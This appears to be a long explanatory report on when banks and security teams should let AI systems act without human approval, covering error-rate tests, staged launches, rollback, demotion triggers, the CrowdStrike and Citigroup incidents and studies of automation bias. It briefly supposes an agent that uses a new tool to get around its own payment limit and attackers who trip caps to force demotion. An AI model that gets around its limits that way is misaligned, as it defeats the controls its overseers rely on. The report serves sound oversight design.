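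Zeimarani and colleagues simulated what happens as a review team shrinks. A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious Pix payment for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night, and in the simulation any payment still waiting after that goes through. One rule used fixed limits to block the payments with the highest scores and refer the next highest to analysts. Another referred fewer payments as the queue grew but left all blocking to analysts.

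With six analysts, the fixed rule let fraudsters take 12% of the money they tried to take and the queue-aware rule let them take 22%, compared with 79% if every payment went through. With three analysts, 77% of the fixed rule's referrals expired before anyone looked at them, and losses rose to 32% under the fixed rule and 31% under the queue-aware rule. The queue-aware rule stopped 40% of the money at the victim's own payment, against 24% for the fixed rule. The fixed rule caught up only by also stopping criminals from moving stolen money onwards, which it could do because the simulation applied it at every bank, a condition that a single bank couldn't count on.

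In an early result, the queue-aware rule appeared clearly better with four analysts, but ten new runs did not confirm this. The exact team size at which a bank should switch rules is therefore unknown. All these figures depend on assumed review times and error rates.

Losses fell further when the simulated bank matched its shifts to when payments arrived, instead of spreading the same hours evenly. Under the fixed rule, the share of referrals that expired fell from 52% to 2%, and losses fell from 27% to 12%. Losses under the queue-aware rule fell less, from 27% to 22%.

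### Sorting actions by how easily they can be undone

For severe actions, the cost rule can require a lower error rate than anyone can demonstrate. If the reviewer is always right, software should act alone only when its chance of being wrong is below the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong action. With a €5 review and a €50 cost for wrongly blocking a payment, that limit is 10%. If wrongly closing a customer's account costs €5,000, the limit is 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the software is wrong less than once in 1,000 closures, a bank would need about 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake.

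Some designs avoid this problem by sorting actions according to how easily staff can reverse them. A security team can unblock an internet address in seconds, but a customer whose account the bank has closed may have missed her wages and opened an account elsewhere. CyberAId, a platform proposed by Fatouros and colleagues, sorts actions this way into three tiers. The examples for tiers 2 and 3 are illustrations.

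| Tier | Cases | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible actions against known threats | The software | Block an address that attackers have used before |
| 2 | Ambiguous cases | The software if its confidence is high enough, otherwise a person | Isolate a laptop that is copying files to an unfamiliar server |
| 3 | Severe actions that are hard to reverse | A person must approve | Close a customer's account |

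Tier 2 still relies on probability, since each of the platform's agents has its own confidence threshold. If those agents are overconfident, cases that should go to a person will stay with the software. Fatouros and colleagues had not tested the tiers when they published the design in 2026. They planned trials on client impersonation, money laundering, high-frequency trading and incident response at a retail bank.

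Other schemes, such as the OCC's tiers, sort whole systems instead of actions. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the form of oversight to the risk of each use and suggest periodic human monitoring for fraud detection. A single form of oversight is too coarse for a fraud system that can both text a customer and close her account. Ghanem assesses the action itself on five criteria: its reversibility, its consequences, its urgency, how easily someone can verify it and how exposed it is to attackers.

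A reversible action can still do lasting harm. Bank of America could have lifted its account freezes at any time, but some lasted for months. Thousands of mobile network customers may also share a single blocked address. Even software in the lowest tier therefore needs an hourly limit on its actions, and its blocks should expire unless someone renews them.

Doing nothing can also be irreversible. A bank can easily release a suspicious payment it has held, but it usually can't recover one it has let through. A completed Pix transfer is final, and in 2025 the central bank's recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual work without measured results, proposes that every autonomous action be authorised, audited and reversible. Taken literally, this would prevent software from approving any of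 Pix's 5.9 billion monthly payments. A more workable rule would let software approve ordinary payments up to a set amount and hold large ones to unfamiliar recipients until a person has checked them.

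## Moving from recommendation to automatic action

After a bank chooses which payments its software may approve alone, it still has to decide when to let the software start. In *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*, a speech he gave as acting head of the OCC, Hsu (2024) divided the adoption of AI into three phases. AI is first an input that gives people information to consider, then a co-pilot that helps them do more, faster, and finally an agent that acts for them. Hsu took the phases from the history of electronic trading, where computers first showed traders prices and forecasts, then guided their trades, and eventually bought and sold by themselves. Inputs and co-pilots correspond roughly to recommendation mode, while Hsu's agents make automatic decisions.

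Hsu proposed a gate before each new phase, which a bank would pass only once it had suitable controls and had settled who was accountable. He wanted banks to choose these gates in advance, because once they are under way, pressure to keep up with competitors makes it hard to judge when to slow down. Weak controls also do more damage in each successive phase. A trader who sees a wrong price on her screen may make one bad trade, but algorithms that trade by themselves have contributed to flash crashes, in which prices collapse within minutes.

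Accountability matters at the gate because an organisation may otherwise try to blame its software. Hsu gave the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after booking his flight. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, but a Canadian tribunal ruled against the airline.

People who design AI agents often say that staff should approve an agent's actions at first and relax that requirement as the agent proves reliable. This is a sensible principle for promotion, which means moving a system to a stage with more freedom. But somebody has to decide how reliable the agent must be, and its record has to cover the same kind of action it will be allowed to take without approval, since drafting 5,000 good letters to customers does not show that an agent can safely release payments.

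### What agreement with reviewers can hide

In recommendation mode, the easiest thing to measure is how often reviewers accept the system's proposals. Even a 99% acceptance rate does not by itself show that the system is ready to act automatically, because reviewers may be accepting proposals without much thought or missing the same cases as the system.

In the earlier example of 1,000 frauds, the reviewer missed 20% of all the frauds but 35% of the 100 that the model underrated. In those 35 cases she and the model would both be wrong, but anyone who counted agreement as success would record 35 successes.

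Ghanem defines a ratio for such shared failures in software security. It is the rate at which a checker misses the builder's own flaws, divided by the rate at which it misses independently planted flaws. For the bank, the ratio would be 35% divided by 20%, or 1.75. It would be 1 if the reviewer and the model failed independently.

Ghanem also points out that a person who sees the system's decision before forming a view is no longer independent of it. In recommendation mode the reviewer normally sees the proposal first, so an acceptance rate of 99% may be weaker evidence than the 94% agreement in the shadow-mode trial, where reviewers couldn't see the system's decisions.

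Replacing the reviewer with a second AI model doesn't necessarily help. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A bank needs some evidence that depends on neither the system nor its usual checker, such as customers' complaints, phone calls to people whose payments it blocked, or planted test cases with known answers.

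### Counting errors by type and severity

A system may be ready to take one action automatically but not another. Wrongly blocking a payment is a false positive, while wrongly closing an alert is a false negative, so a good record on blocking payments is no reason to let the system close alerts automatically.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how serious the mistakes are. Two systems that each make 30 mistakes in 10,000 decisions are both 99.7% accurate. One might wrongly hold 30 small payments at a cost of €50 each, or €1,500 in total. The other might wrongly hold 28 such payments and release two payments of €40,000 each to thieves, which would cost €81,400. Only the first might be fit to act alone.

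### What 3,000 cases without an error prove

If a system has a true error rate *p* and the cases are independent, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 cases without an error, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the system takes 10,000 actions a day, the test has not ruled out ten errors a day, or 3,650 a year. The true number may be much lower, but 3,000 cases are too few to show that.

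A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the bank would then need about 4,700 cases to support the same claim of 0.1%.

Teams can also use the rule to plan a test. This table applies it to a security team that wants software to isolate machines. The acceptable rates are invented, and the last column assumes that the team checks ten proposed isolations a day for each kind of machine.

| Machine wrongly isolated | Highest acceptable error rate | Cases needed without an error | Time needed |
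|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 month |
| Shared file server | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 months |
| Payment server | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 82 years |

The team could reasonably let the system isolate laptops automatically after a month's trial. No feasible trial would be long enough for payment servers, so the team should deny the system permission to isolate them at all.

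### Why the true risk may be higher

The formula assumes independent cases. If 3,000 alerts came from 60 incidents that each set off 50 similar alerts, the team has effectively watched the system handle about 60 cases, and the upper bound is closer to 5% than to 0.1%.

Severe errors may be too rare to appear in the test. If one action in 20,000 causes a serious outage, there is an 86% chance that a test of 3,000 cases will include none. At 10,000 actions a day, the promoted system would cause such an outage every two days on average.

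A team can also mislead itself by checking the results repeatedly. Suppose it restarts the count after every error and promotes the system as soon as it handles 3,000 cases in a row without one. A system that is wrong once in 1,000 cases has only a 5% chance of passing on any one attempt. With unlimited attempts, it will eventually pass, after about 19,000 cases on average, or less than a week at 3,600 cases a day. The team should instead fix the number of attempts in advance and require a longer run without an error in each. If it allows five attempts of about 4,600 cases each, the overall chance of promoting such a system stays below 5%.

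The test cases also come from the past. A bank that tested its system in February knows little about how it will handle the week before Christmas, when people buy unusual things from unfamiliar shops. Deng's proof about past labels and current error rates applies here too.

Adversaries weaken the inference most of all, because they don't send random cases. A fraudster who discovers one kind of payment that the system wrongly approves will keep sending it. A weakness that affected one test case in 100,000 can become a common error within days. The bank should hire testers to search for such weaknesses, but they won't find them all, so it also needs to limit how much damage the system can do.

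### A limited launch

The EU's rules on controlled deployment require investment firms to set limits before a trading algorithm goes live. A security team can do the same voluntarily, for example at a hypothetical company with 8,000 laptops whose detection system has done well in recommendation mode.

At launch, isolating a laptop is the only action the team lets the system take without approval. The system may not disable an employee's account or act on a server. If complaints start, staff will know which permission to withdraw.

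The team begins with 200 laptops from all departments. The IT department's machines would be more convenient, but IT staff run unusual programs and might fix a problem without reporting it.

The system may isolate at most three laptops an hour. If it tries to isolate a fourth, it returns to recommendation mode and alerts an analyst. A real outbreak could reach this cap too, so someone has to be available to approve further isolations. The program that enforces the cap should run separately from the detection system, so that a fault in one doesn't disable the other.

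Where money is involved, the bank has to cap value as well as rate. The agent in the OCC example could release held payments of up to $500 each, and no more than 50 an hour. The largest possible loss is then

value cap × hourly cap × hours until the agent stops

or $25,000 an hour. If staff took two hours to notice a problem, the bank could lose $50,000. Software could stop the agent sooner, for instance when its releases reached a daily total of $30,000. Larger payments would still need a person's approval.

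The team should test its rollback before the launch. It can isolate a few of its own laptops, release them and time how long this takes. McAfee's correction in 2010 could not reach offline machines, so the team should check that the release command still reaches an isolated laptop. Rolling back the software doesn't undo actions it has already taken, so a bank that suspends a payment agent in seconds may still spend months trying to recover the money.

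Finally, people keep checking some decisions after they take effect. With only a few isolations a week, analysts can examine every one. A bank whose system takes 10,000 actions a day could check a random 5%. At five minutes each, the 500 daily checks would occupy about six people, who would have checked 3,000 new cases after six days. Staff should also sample cases where the system did nothing, to look for intrusions it missed.

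The 200 laptops are mainly for testing what recommendation mode left untested, such as the caps, the release command and the helpdesk's response. They will produce too few isolations to improve the estimate of the error rate much. If the tested parts work through at least one month-end, the team can move to 2,000 laptops and then to all 8,000.

### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. The company released new versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike also sent out files of detection patterns, which let Falcon look for new attack techniques without a new version. It did not release these files in stages, and they had not gone through the same internal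 tests and reviews, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), but by then many computers were crashing and restarting in a loop. Microsoft estimated that the file affected about 8.5 million devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were under 1% of all Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines.

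CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the new type of pattern, which had 21 fields, and the program on customers' computers, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. CrowdStrike's tests and earlier releases accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never had to look for the missing value. The July file was the first to require something specific there, so the program tried to read a 21st value and went past the end of its list. Falcon runs partly in the core of Windows, where such an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's validation software had approved the file because it, too, was designed on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values.

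CrowdStrike had released the file based on a stress test in March, its trust in the validation software, and the success of four earlier releases. Even if those releases had been independent tests, the exact formula above would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 53%. They provided less evidence than that, because none of them used the part of the program that failed.

A staged release would have limited the fault to far fewer machines. If the first stage had included one in 1,000 of the computers that crashed, about 8,500 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Computers crashed soon after receiving the file, so even an hour between stages would probably have been enough to reveal the fault. CrowdStrike was only trying to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so waiting a day would probably have done little harm.

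CrowdStrike reported that it now releases these files in stages too. A file that passes an initial trial goes to successively larger groups of computers. After each step, the company waits, collects data on crashes, false positives and performance, and withdraws the file if it finds a problem. Customers can choose when and where to install the files. CrowdStrike also changed the program so that it checks whether a value exists before reading it, added tests that require a specific value in every field, and hired two outside firms to review the code.

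By 29 July, the number of Windows computers online and running Falcon had returned to about 99% of its level the week before the update. CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file in little more than an hour, but recovering the machines took days. A rollback test should measure both how long it takes to withdraw a change and how long it takes to restore the affected machines.

### When to take the permission away

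Demotion returns a system to a stage with less freedom to act. A named person should decide on each promotion, but demotion should not have to wait for a meeting. One severe error, such as isolating a payment server, should be enough to trigger demotion, as should a sudden jump in the number of actions or a week in which staff were too busy to do the checks.

For ordinary errors, the trigger has to allow for chance. A bank that accepts an error rate of 1% and checks 300 actions a week should expect about three errors a week. If eight errors in a week trigger a demotion, a system still at 1% will reach that number by chance about once in 84 weeks. If the true rate has risen to 3%, the check has about a two-thirds chance of detecting this in any given week. A lower trigger would detect the rise sooner but would demote a sound system more often.

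Demoting a system works only if there are enough people to take over its decisions. A bank that cuts its reviewers from 40 to 10 after promoting a system can examine only 900 payments a day if it has to demote the system. The bank could keep more reviewers than it normally needs, or train other staff to help. It could also narrow the system's permissions instead of removing them, for example by letting it continue to act automatically on payments under £50.

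Attackers may also try to cause a demotion. If four attempted isolations in an hour switch the system to recommendation mode, an intruder who knows this could set off four false alarms on unimportant laptops before attacking the one he wants. The team can make this harder by setting a separate cap for each department and keeping a few well-tested responses automatic at all times.

### When the vendor changes something

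The evidence for letting a system act automatically concerns one version of that system, and a vendor can change the version without the bank doing anything. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the Financial Stability Board's final guidance as warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change, especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts. Different changes need different tests, as the payment agent illustrates.

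| Change | What could go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | A score of 90% no longer means the same risk | Calibration and past cases, then live cases in shadow mode |
| New instructions | Told to resolve cases faster, the agent stops referring doubtful ones | Cases near its limits and cases that it should refuse or refer |
| A new tool | The agent can now edit a customer's list of trusted recipients, and so get around its own limit | Permissions, caps, the automatic stop and resistance to attack |

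When the bank changes the model or its instructions, it can save time by running the old and new versions on the same 5,000 past cases and reviewing only those where the decisions differ. If there are 60, one person can review them in five hours. The reviewer may find that the new version is better in 50 cases and worse in ten, all involving elderly customers. The change in overall accuracy would not have revealed this pattern.

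Replaying old cases is not enough to test a new tool, because the old records contain no examples of its use. The bank should treat any action the tool makes possible as new, and start it in recommendation mode.

None of this is possible if the vendor installs a change without warning. The bank therefore needs a contract that gives it notice and lets it keep the old version while it tests. In July 2024, CrowdStrike's customers could stay on an older version of the program, but they could not hold back new pattern files.

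Frequent model updates create a problem that testing can't fully solve. If a vendor updates its model every month and the bank sees 500 relevant cases a month, no version will reach 3,000 cases. The bank can carry over older results for cases that both versions decide the same way, but it then has to assume that the versions would also agree on cases it hasn't replayed. It should keep the caps low enough that the harm would be tolerable if that assumption turned out to be wrong.

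### Staying too long or moving too soon

Gates are of little use if a firm never opens them, or opens them whenever it needs to save money. The financial pressure to open them is considerable, since the bank would need about 111 reviewers to approve all 10,000 daily actions at five minutes each, but only six to check a 5% sample.

Some evidence suggests that firms give in to such pressure. Bank of America replaced investigations with an automatic filter when it couldn't keep up with claims. Hsu offers an older parallel from the market in over-the-counter derivatives, contracts that firms trade privately. Between 2002 and 2005, trading grew faster than the big dealers could process it, and unconfirmed trades piled up. Firms said they had put off fixes partly because they feared losing business if transactions slowed. The parallel is imperfect, since the dealers' problem was slow manual processing,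 but it supports Hsu's point that firms find it hard to pause once competitors are growing.

In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), 18 senior practitioners described how their organisations use AI in software engineering. One, from a government ministry, said 94% of its staff used generative AI every day while the ministry was still writing its policies. Daily use of a chatbot is very different from automatic action, but it shows how easily staff can adopt AI before the rules for it are written.

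It is harder to show that firms stay in recommendation mode for too long. The British survey of October 2026 found very few agents with broad autonomy, but a single survey can't distinguish firms that are stuck from firms that are still collecting evidence or have good reason to stay where they are. Bosch and colleagues argue that more autonomy is not inherently better, because giving AI more authority than an organisation's controls can support creates risk, while giving it less creates needless friction. They present this as a hypothesis to be tested. If it is right, a security team that sees two serious intrusions a year may be wise to permanently require human approval for its most disruptive responses.

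Nobody appears to have followed a group of firms for several years to see how many systems they promote, how long it takes and whether they base the decision on cost or evidence. In the meantime, a firm can guard against both mistakes by setting a review date along with its criteria. On that date, it must promote the system, withdraw it or record a reason for waiting. If it is waiting because it has seen too few cases, it can use the rule of three to calculate how many more it needs.

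## How well human reviewers catch a system's errors

A firm that keeps a system in recommendation mode relies on its reviewers to notice the system's mistakes. The payment examples assumed a reviewer who misses 20% of frauds. The few existing measurements of real reviewers suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on what reviewers see before they decide.

### Automation bias, alert fatigue and loss of skill

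Automation bias can affect the first case of the day. Suppose an employee reports an e-mail with a slightly odd sender address, and the software labels it harmless. An analyst working alone would have looked up the address. Seeing the label, she doesn't look it up, or she notices the address but assumes the software has taken it into account. Hiring a second analyst to share the queue would not help, because he would see the same label.

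Alert fatigue comes from large numbers of alerts and frequent false alarms. An analyst who has closed 95 harmless alerts in a row may look less carefully at the next one, even if she distrusts the software that raised it. AI agents that repeatedly ask for permission can cause a similar problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

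Reviewer fatigue is hard to measure. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared two groups judging simulated alerts, of which 50% were false for the first group and 86% for the second. The second group's precision, the share of the alerts they confirmed that were real attacks, was 47% lower, and they took 40% longer, but they did not detect significantly fewer attacks. The higher share of false alarms could by itself explain the lower precision, even if the second group's judgement was no worse. For example, an analyst who recognises 80% of attacks and wrongly confirms 20% of false alarms would have a precision of 80% on the first group's alerts and 39% on the second's, while being equally careful with both. The experiment was also too short to reproduce the effects of months of night shifts.

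Reducing the number of alerts may not reduce the strain on reviewers by as much. The University at Buffalo School of Management's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* reports, based on 32 interviews with security professionals, that AI tools cut the number of alerts but left people to interpret complex explanations, confidence scores and evidence trails.

Loss of skill takes much longer to develop. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. An analyst who has only approved the software's reports for two years may struggle to investigate an intrusion herself. This matters when a bank demotes a system, because it needs people who can still do the system's work.

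The evidence on how AI use affects human skill is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking sustained use of AI to overreliance and weaker critical thinking. But in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people who began a set of cybersecurity tasks with a language model's help did better on later tasks without it. Both findings could be true, because a novice may learn from a model's explanations, while an expert who relies on it for years may get out of practice. Settling this would require a study that follows the same analysts for several years.

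### Security analysts shown a wrong verdict

The most useful numbers come from the trial of Microsoft's phishing agent, in which Bono randomly divided 167 professional security analysts into three groups. Of these analysts, 52 worked without the agent, 56 saw its verdicts and reasons, and 59 received e-mails in the order the agent had chosen but did not know an agent was involved. Each analyst classified 25 e-mails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious.

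The agent had judged all the e-mails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors by reversing the verdict on some e-mails and attaching a plausible explanation taken from a similar e-mail. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious e-mail whose verdict had been changed to harmless and one harmless e-mail whose verdict had been changed to malicious. The table compares the analysts who saw the verdicts with those who worked alone.

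| E-mail | Wrong answers, working alone | Wrong answers, seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, labelled malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless, labelled harmless | 35% | 14% |
| Malicious, wrongly labelled harmless | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless, wrongly labelled malicious | 48% | 54% |

Only the differences in the second and third rows are statistically significant. The agent's advice prevented many false alarms when it correctly labelled an e-mail harmless. But when it labelled an attack harmless, analysts missed the attack nearly three times as often as analysts working without the agent. Each analyst saw one such e-mail, so the comparison is between about 26 misses among 56 analysts and 9 among 52, which is too few to establish the exact size of the effect.

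Bono told the analysts that 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right, so 100 such verdicts would include five attacks. The agent's advice would prevent about 20 false alarms and cause about 1.5 additional missed attacks, so it is worth having unless a missed attack does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. An e-mail that steals an administrator's password could easily do that much harm.

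Telling the analysts how often the agent was wrong did not stop them from following its errors, though Bono did not test whether the warning helped. That is a problem for the EU's AI Act, which relies partly on making overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of writing this psychological concept into the law.

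Analysts did not follow the agent's "malicious" verdicts as they did its "harmless" ones, possibly because accepting a "harmless" verdict lets them move on, while a "malicious" one prompts them to look for the evidence. Practitioners seem right to worry about missed attacks. Those interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) were most concerned that an over-trusted language model might let attacks through, whereas earlier research had found more concern about false alarms. Many interviewees were still willing to adopt such models because of competitive pressure.

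Reviewers seem to catch fewer errors when the work is difficult. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study in which people who had help from a language model did better at routine tasks such as spotting phishing. When they had to match defences to complex threats, they sometimes followed wrong suggestions and their answers became less reliable. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, some participants gave up a correct answer for a confident wrong one, while others ignored correct advice because it sounded hesitant.

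### Lenders and recruiters who overrule the machine

Bankers don't necessarily follow advice that readily. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a much larger experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

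First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. To imitate a loan, the researchers gave each of them a sum that tripled and let them decide how much to return to the lender. To imitate a job, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, among other information, and favoured men and Germans, whereas the "fair" models left out both.

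Each of the 1,411 professionals chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 saw recommendations from a fair model and 477 saw recommendations from a generic one. The researchers told those with AI which kind of model they had, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants did.

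The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair model, while with the generic model they favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

Participants did not follow either model closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model, and on average they earned no more with AI than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

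This is compatible with the finding about women, because a recommendation can influence many decisions slightly without determining any of them. If a biased model shifts every choice a little towards men, a reviewer who overrules it for unrelated reasons will not cancel the shift. A bank whose staff reject nearly half of the recommendations could therefore wrongly conclude that they are correcting the model's bias.

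EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion for this kind of review, though the professionals were judging strangers in a game for a few euros. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI system. They also wanted to know whether their decisions had been right. Many loan officers never find this out about the people they refuse.

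### Whether a person and a machine do better together

A reviewer can miss many errors and still be useful if she catches some that the machine would have made alone. The best-known summary of the evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but did worse, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations, than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when people were better than the AI at the task, and to fall short when the AI was better. They also tended to fall short in tasks that involved making a decision, as a reviewer's work does.

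Those experiments predate the current models, but Bono's later trial fits the same pattern. He reports a 77% gain in accuracy, measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are right. The score rose from 0.53 for analysts alone to 0.93 for analysts who reviewed only what the agent called malicious. But the agent alone had a perfect score on the same e-mails. Analysts rejected 12% of its correct "malicious" verdicts, which lowered the share of attacks found from 100% to 88%.

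No agent is perfect in use, so Bono also calculated the result for one that finds 80% of attacks and is right in 80% of its alarms. Having an analyst check the alarms raises the share that are right to 88% but lowers the share of attacks found to 70%. At the error rates in the table, an analyst checking 100 alarms would release about nine harmless e-mails and about ten attacks. If a missed attack costs the company more than a false alarm, it would be better to block all 100 e-mails automatically.

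This study is a weak basis for removing analysts in general. The participants came from outside Microsoft, so they could not recognise a supplier's name or ask the employee who had reported an e-mail. An analyst who can do these things has information that the agent lacks and may improve on its decisions. A bank should test whether its own reviewers add protection before assuming that they do, especially in tasks where its software already outperforms them.

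### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, software at Citigroup's London trading firm checked a person's work, whereas in the experiments people had checked software. The outcome depended largely on whether the person could dismiss the check. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of financial firms, each described the incident in a *Final Notice* (2024).

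A trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The trader then checked one other field, which should have shown the basket's true value. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected to see.

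A pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five concerned hard limits that the trader could not override. The other 646 were soft warnings, and the trader could dismiss them all with one click, without reading them. The soft warning about the basket's total value would have been the most useful, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the value.

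| Check | Could the trader dismiss it? | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 646 soft warnings | Yes | Nothing |
| Limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares per order | No | 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Final confirmation showing a total of about $196 billion | Yes | Nothing |
| Rejection of orders with missing data or for closed markets | No | 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | No | Most of 242 orders worth $163 billion |
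| 284 alerts to the staff monitoring large orders | Not shown to the trader | Nothing |

The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

The hard limits did far more than the warnings and needed no attention on the day, but they still depended on people to set and review them, and they were badly set. A limit on the whole basket would have cancelled all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the London desk had none. Another control suspended trading in a share after its price moved by a set percentage. The firm had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

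The monitoring staff did no better than the trader at catching the error. The usual team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on the 284 alerts. A separate team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team did not e-mail about the problem until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The trader finally caught the mistake after opening a separate risk system at 09:07. The trader expected it to show that the desk held about $1.1 billion more in shares than it had sold, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. This check compared a definite expectation with information from another source, while clicking "OK" on a list of warnings required neither.

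### The dispute over approving each case

Ben Green, a critic of case-by-case approval, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people can't perform the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies also cause harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and shifting blame for errors to the employees who were supposed to catch them. He wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they use an algorithm. Green wrote about governments, but a bank could meet the same requirement by testing its reviewers.

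Officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board argued in 2026 that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to the Risk.net article *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before they used the technology.

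Mitchell and colleagues add that approving an agent's work weakens the ability needed to review it, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, messages and tool calls faster than its user can read them, and she is usually also trying to do her own work, so she starts to take shortcuts. The paper cites experienced programmers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues still want to keep people involved. They want developers to design agents that people can oversee, and employers to rotate staff and preserve their skills.

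Defenders of individual review emphasise cases that the software was not built for. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, studied lending and calls human judgement indispensable to it, particularly in ambiguous cases. For example, a loan officer can learn that an applicant's income fell because she was on parental leave and that she is back at work. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre also thought they could assess a person's situation better than software could. Defenders also value being able to appeal to someone who can change the result, and knowing who is answerable for it.

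These arguments conflict less than they seem to because they draw on different situations. The critics' evidence concerns people who approve a stream of mostly routine recommendations. The defenders' best examples involve a few unusual cases in which the reviewer has time and relevant information that the software lacks. However, reviewers often believe they have such information when they don't, which weakens the defenders' argument. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals constantly overruled the model and gained nothing by doing so.

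Making someone accountable for the whole process can replace some human approvals, but not all. Suppose a bank makes one executive responsible for its fraud filter. She sets its limits, has staff check a random sample of its decisions, and answers to the regulator if it blocks too many honest customers. If the sample shows that reviewers rarely improve on the filter, she can reasonably stop having them approve each block. But a customer whose payment is wrongly blocked still needs someone to review the case and release the money, and EU law gives customers a right to human intervention if an automated decision affects them seriously enough. The executive should also keep individual approval for rare, severe actions such as closing an account, since a random sample would find the mistake too late.

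The executive is also responsible for any approval step that remains. The regulators took this approach with Citigroup. In their notices, they attributed the mistake to a trader, but they fined the firm for a lack of limits, a badly designed pop-up and poor monitoring. The Financial Stability Board likewise says that firms and individuals stay accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

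### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Bono's trial gives some idea of what a firm could gain by having reviewers record their own decision before they see the advice. Analysts who saw no verdict caught 83% of the attacks, while those shown a "harmless" verdict attributed to the agent caught 54% of the same attacks. But Bono did not test showing the verdict afterwards, which might lead some analysts to abandon a correct answer. Analysts who worked without the verdict also raised more than twice as many false alarms on harmless e-mails. Hiding the advice is therefore most useful where a missed error would be very expensive.

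### Planting errors

A firm can insert cases with known answers into the queue, as Bono did, and count how many its reviewers miss. This measures the quality of review directly, but his trial did not test whether it also makes reviewers more careful.

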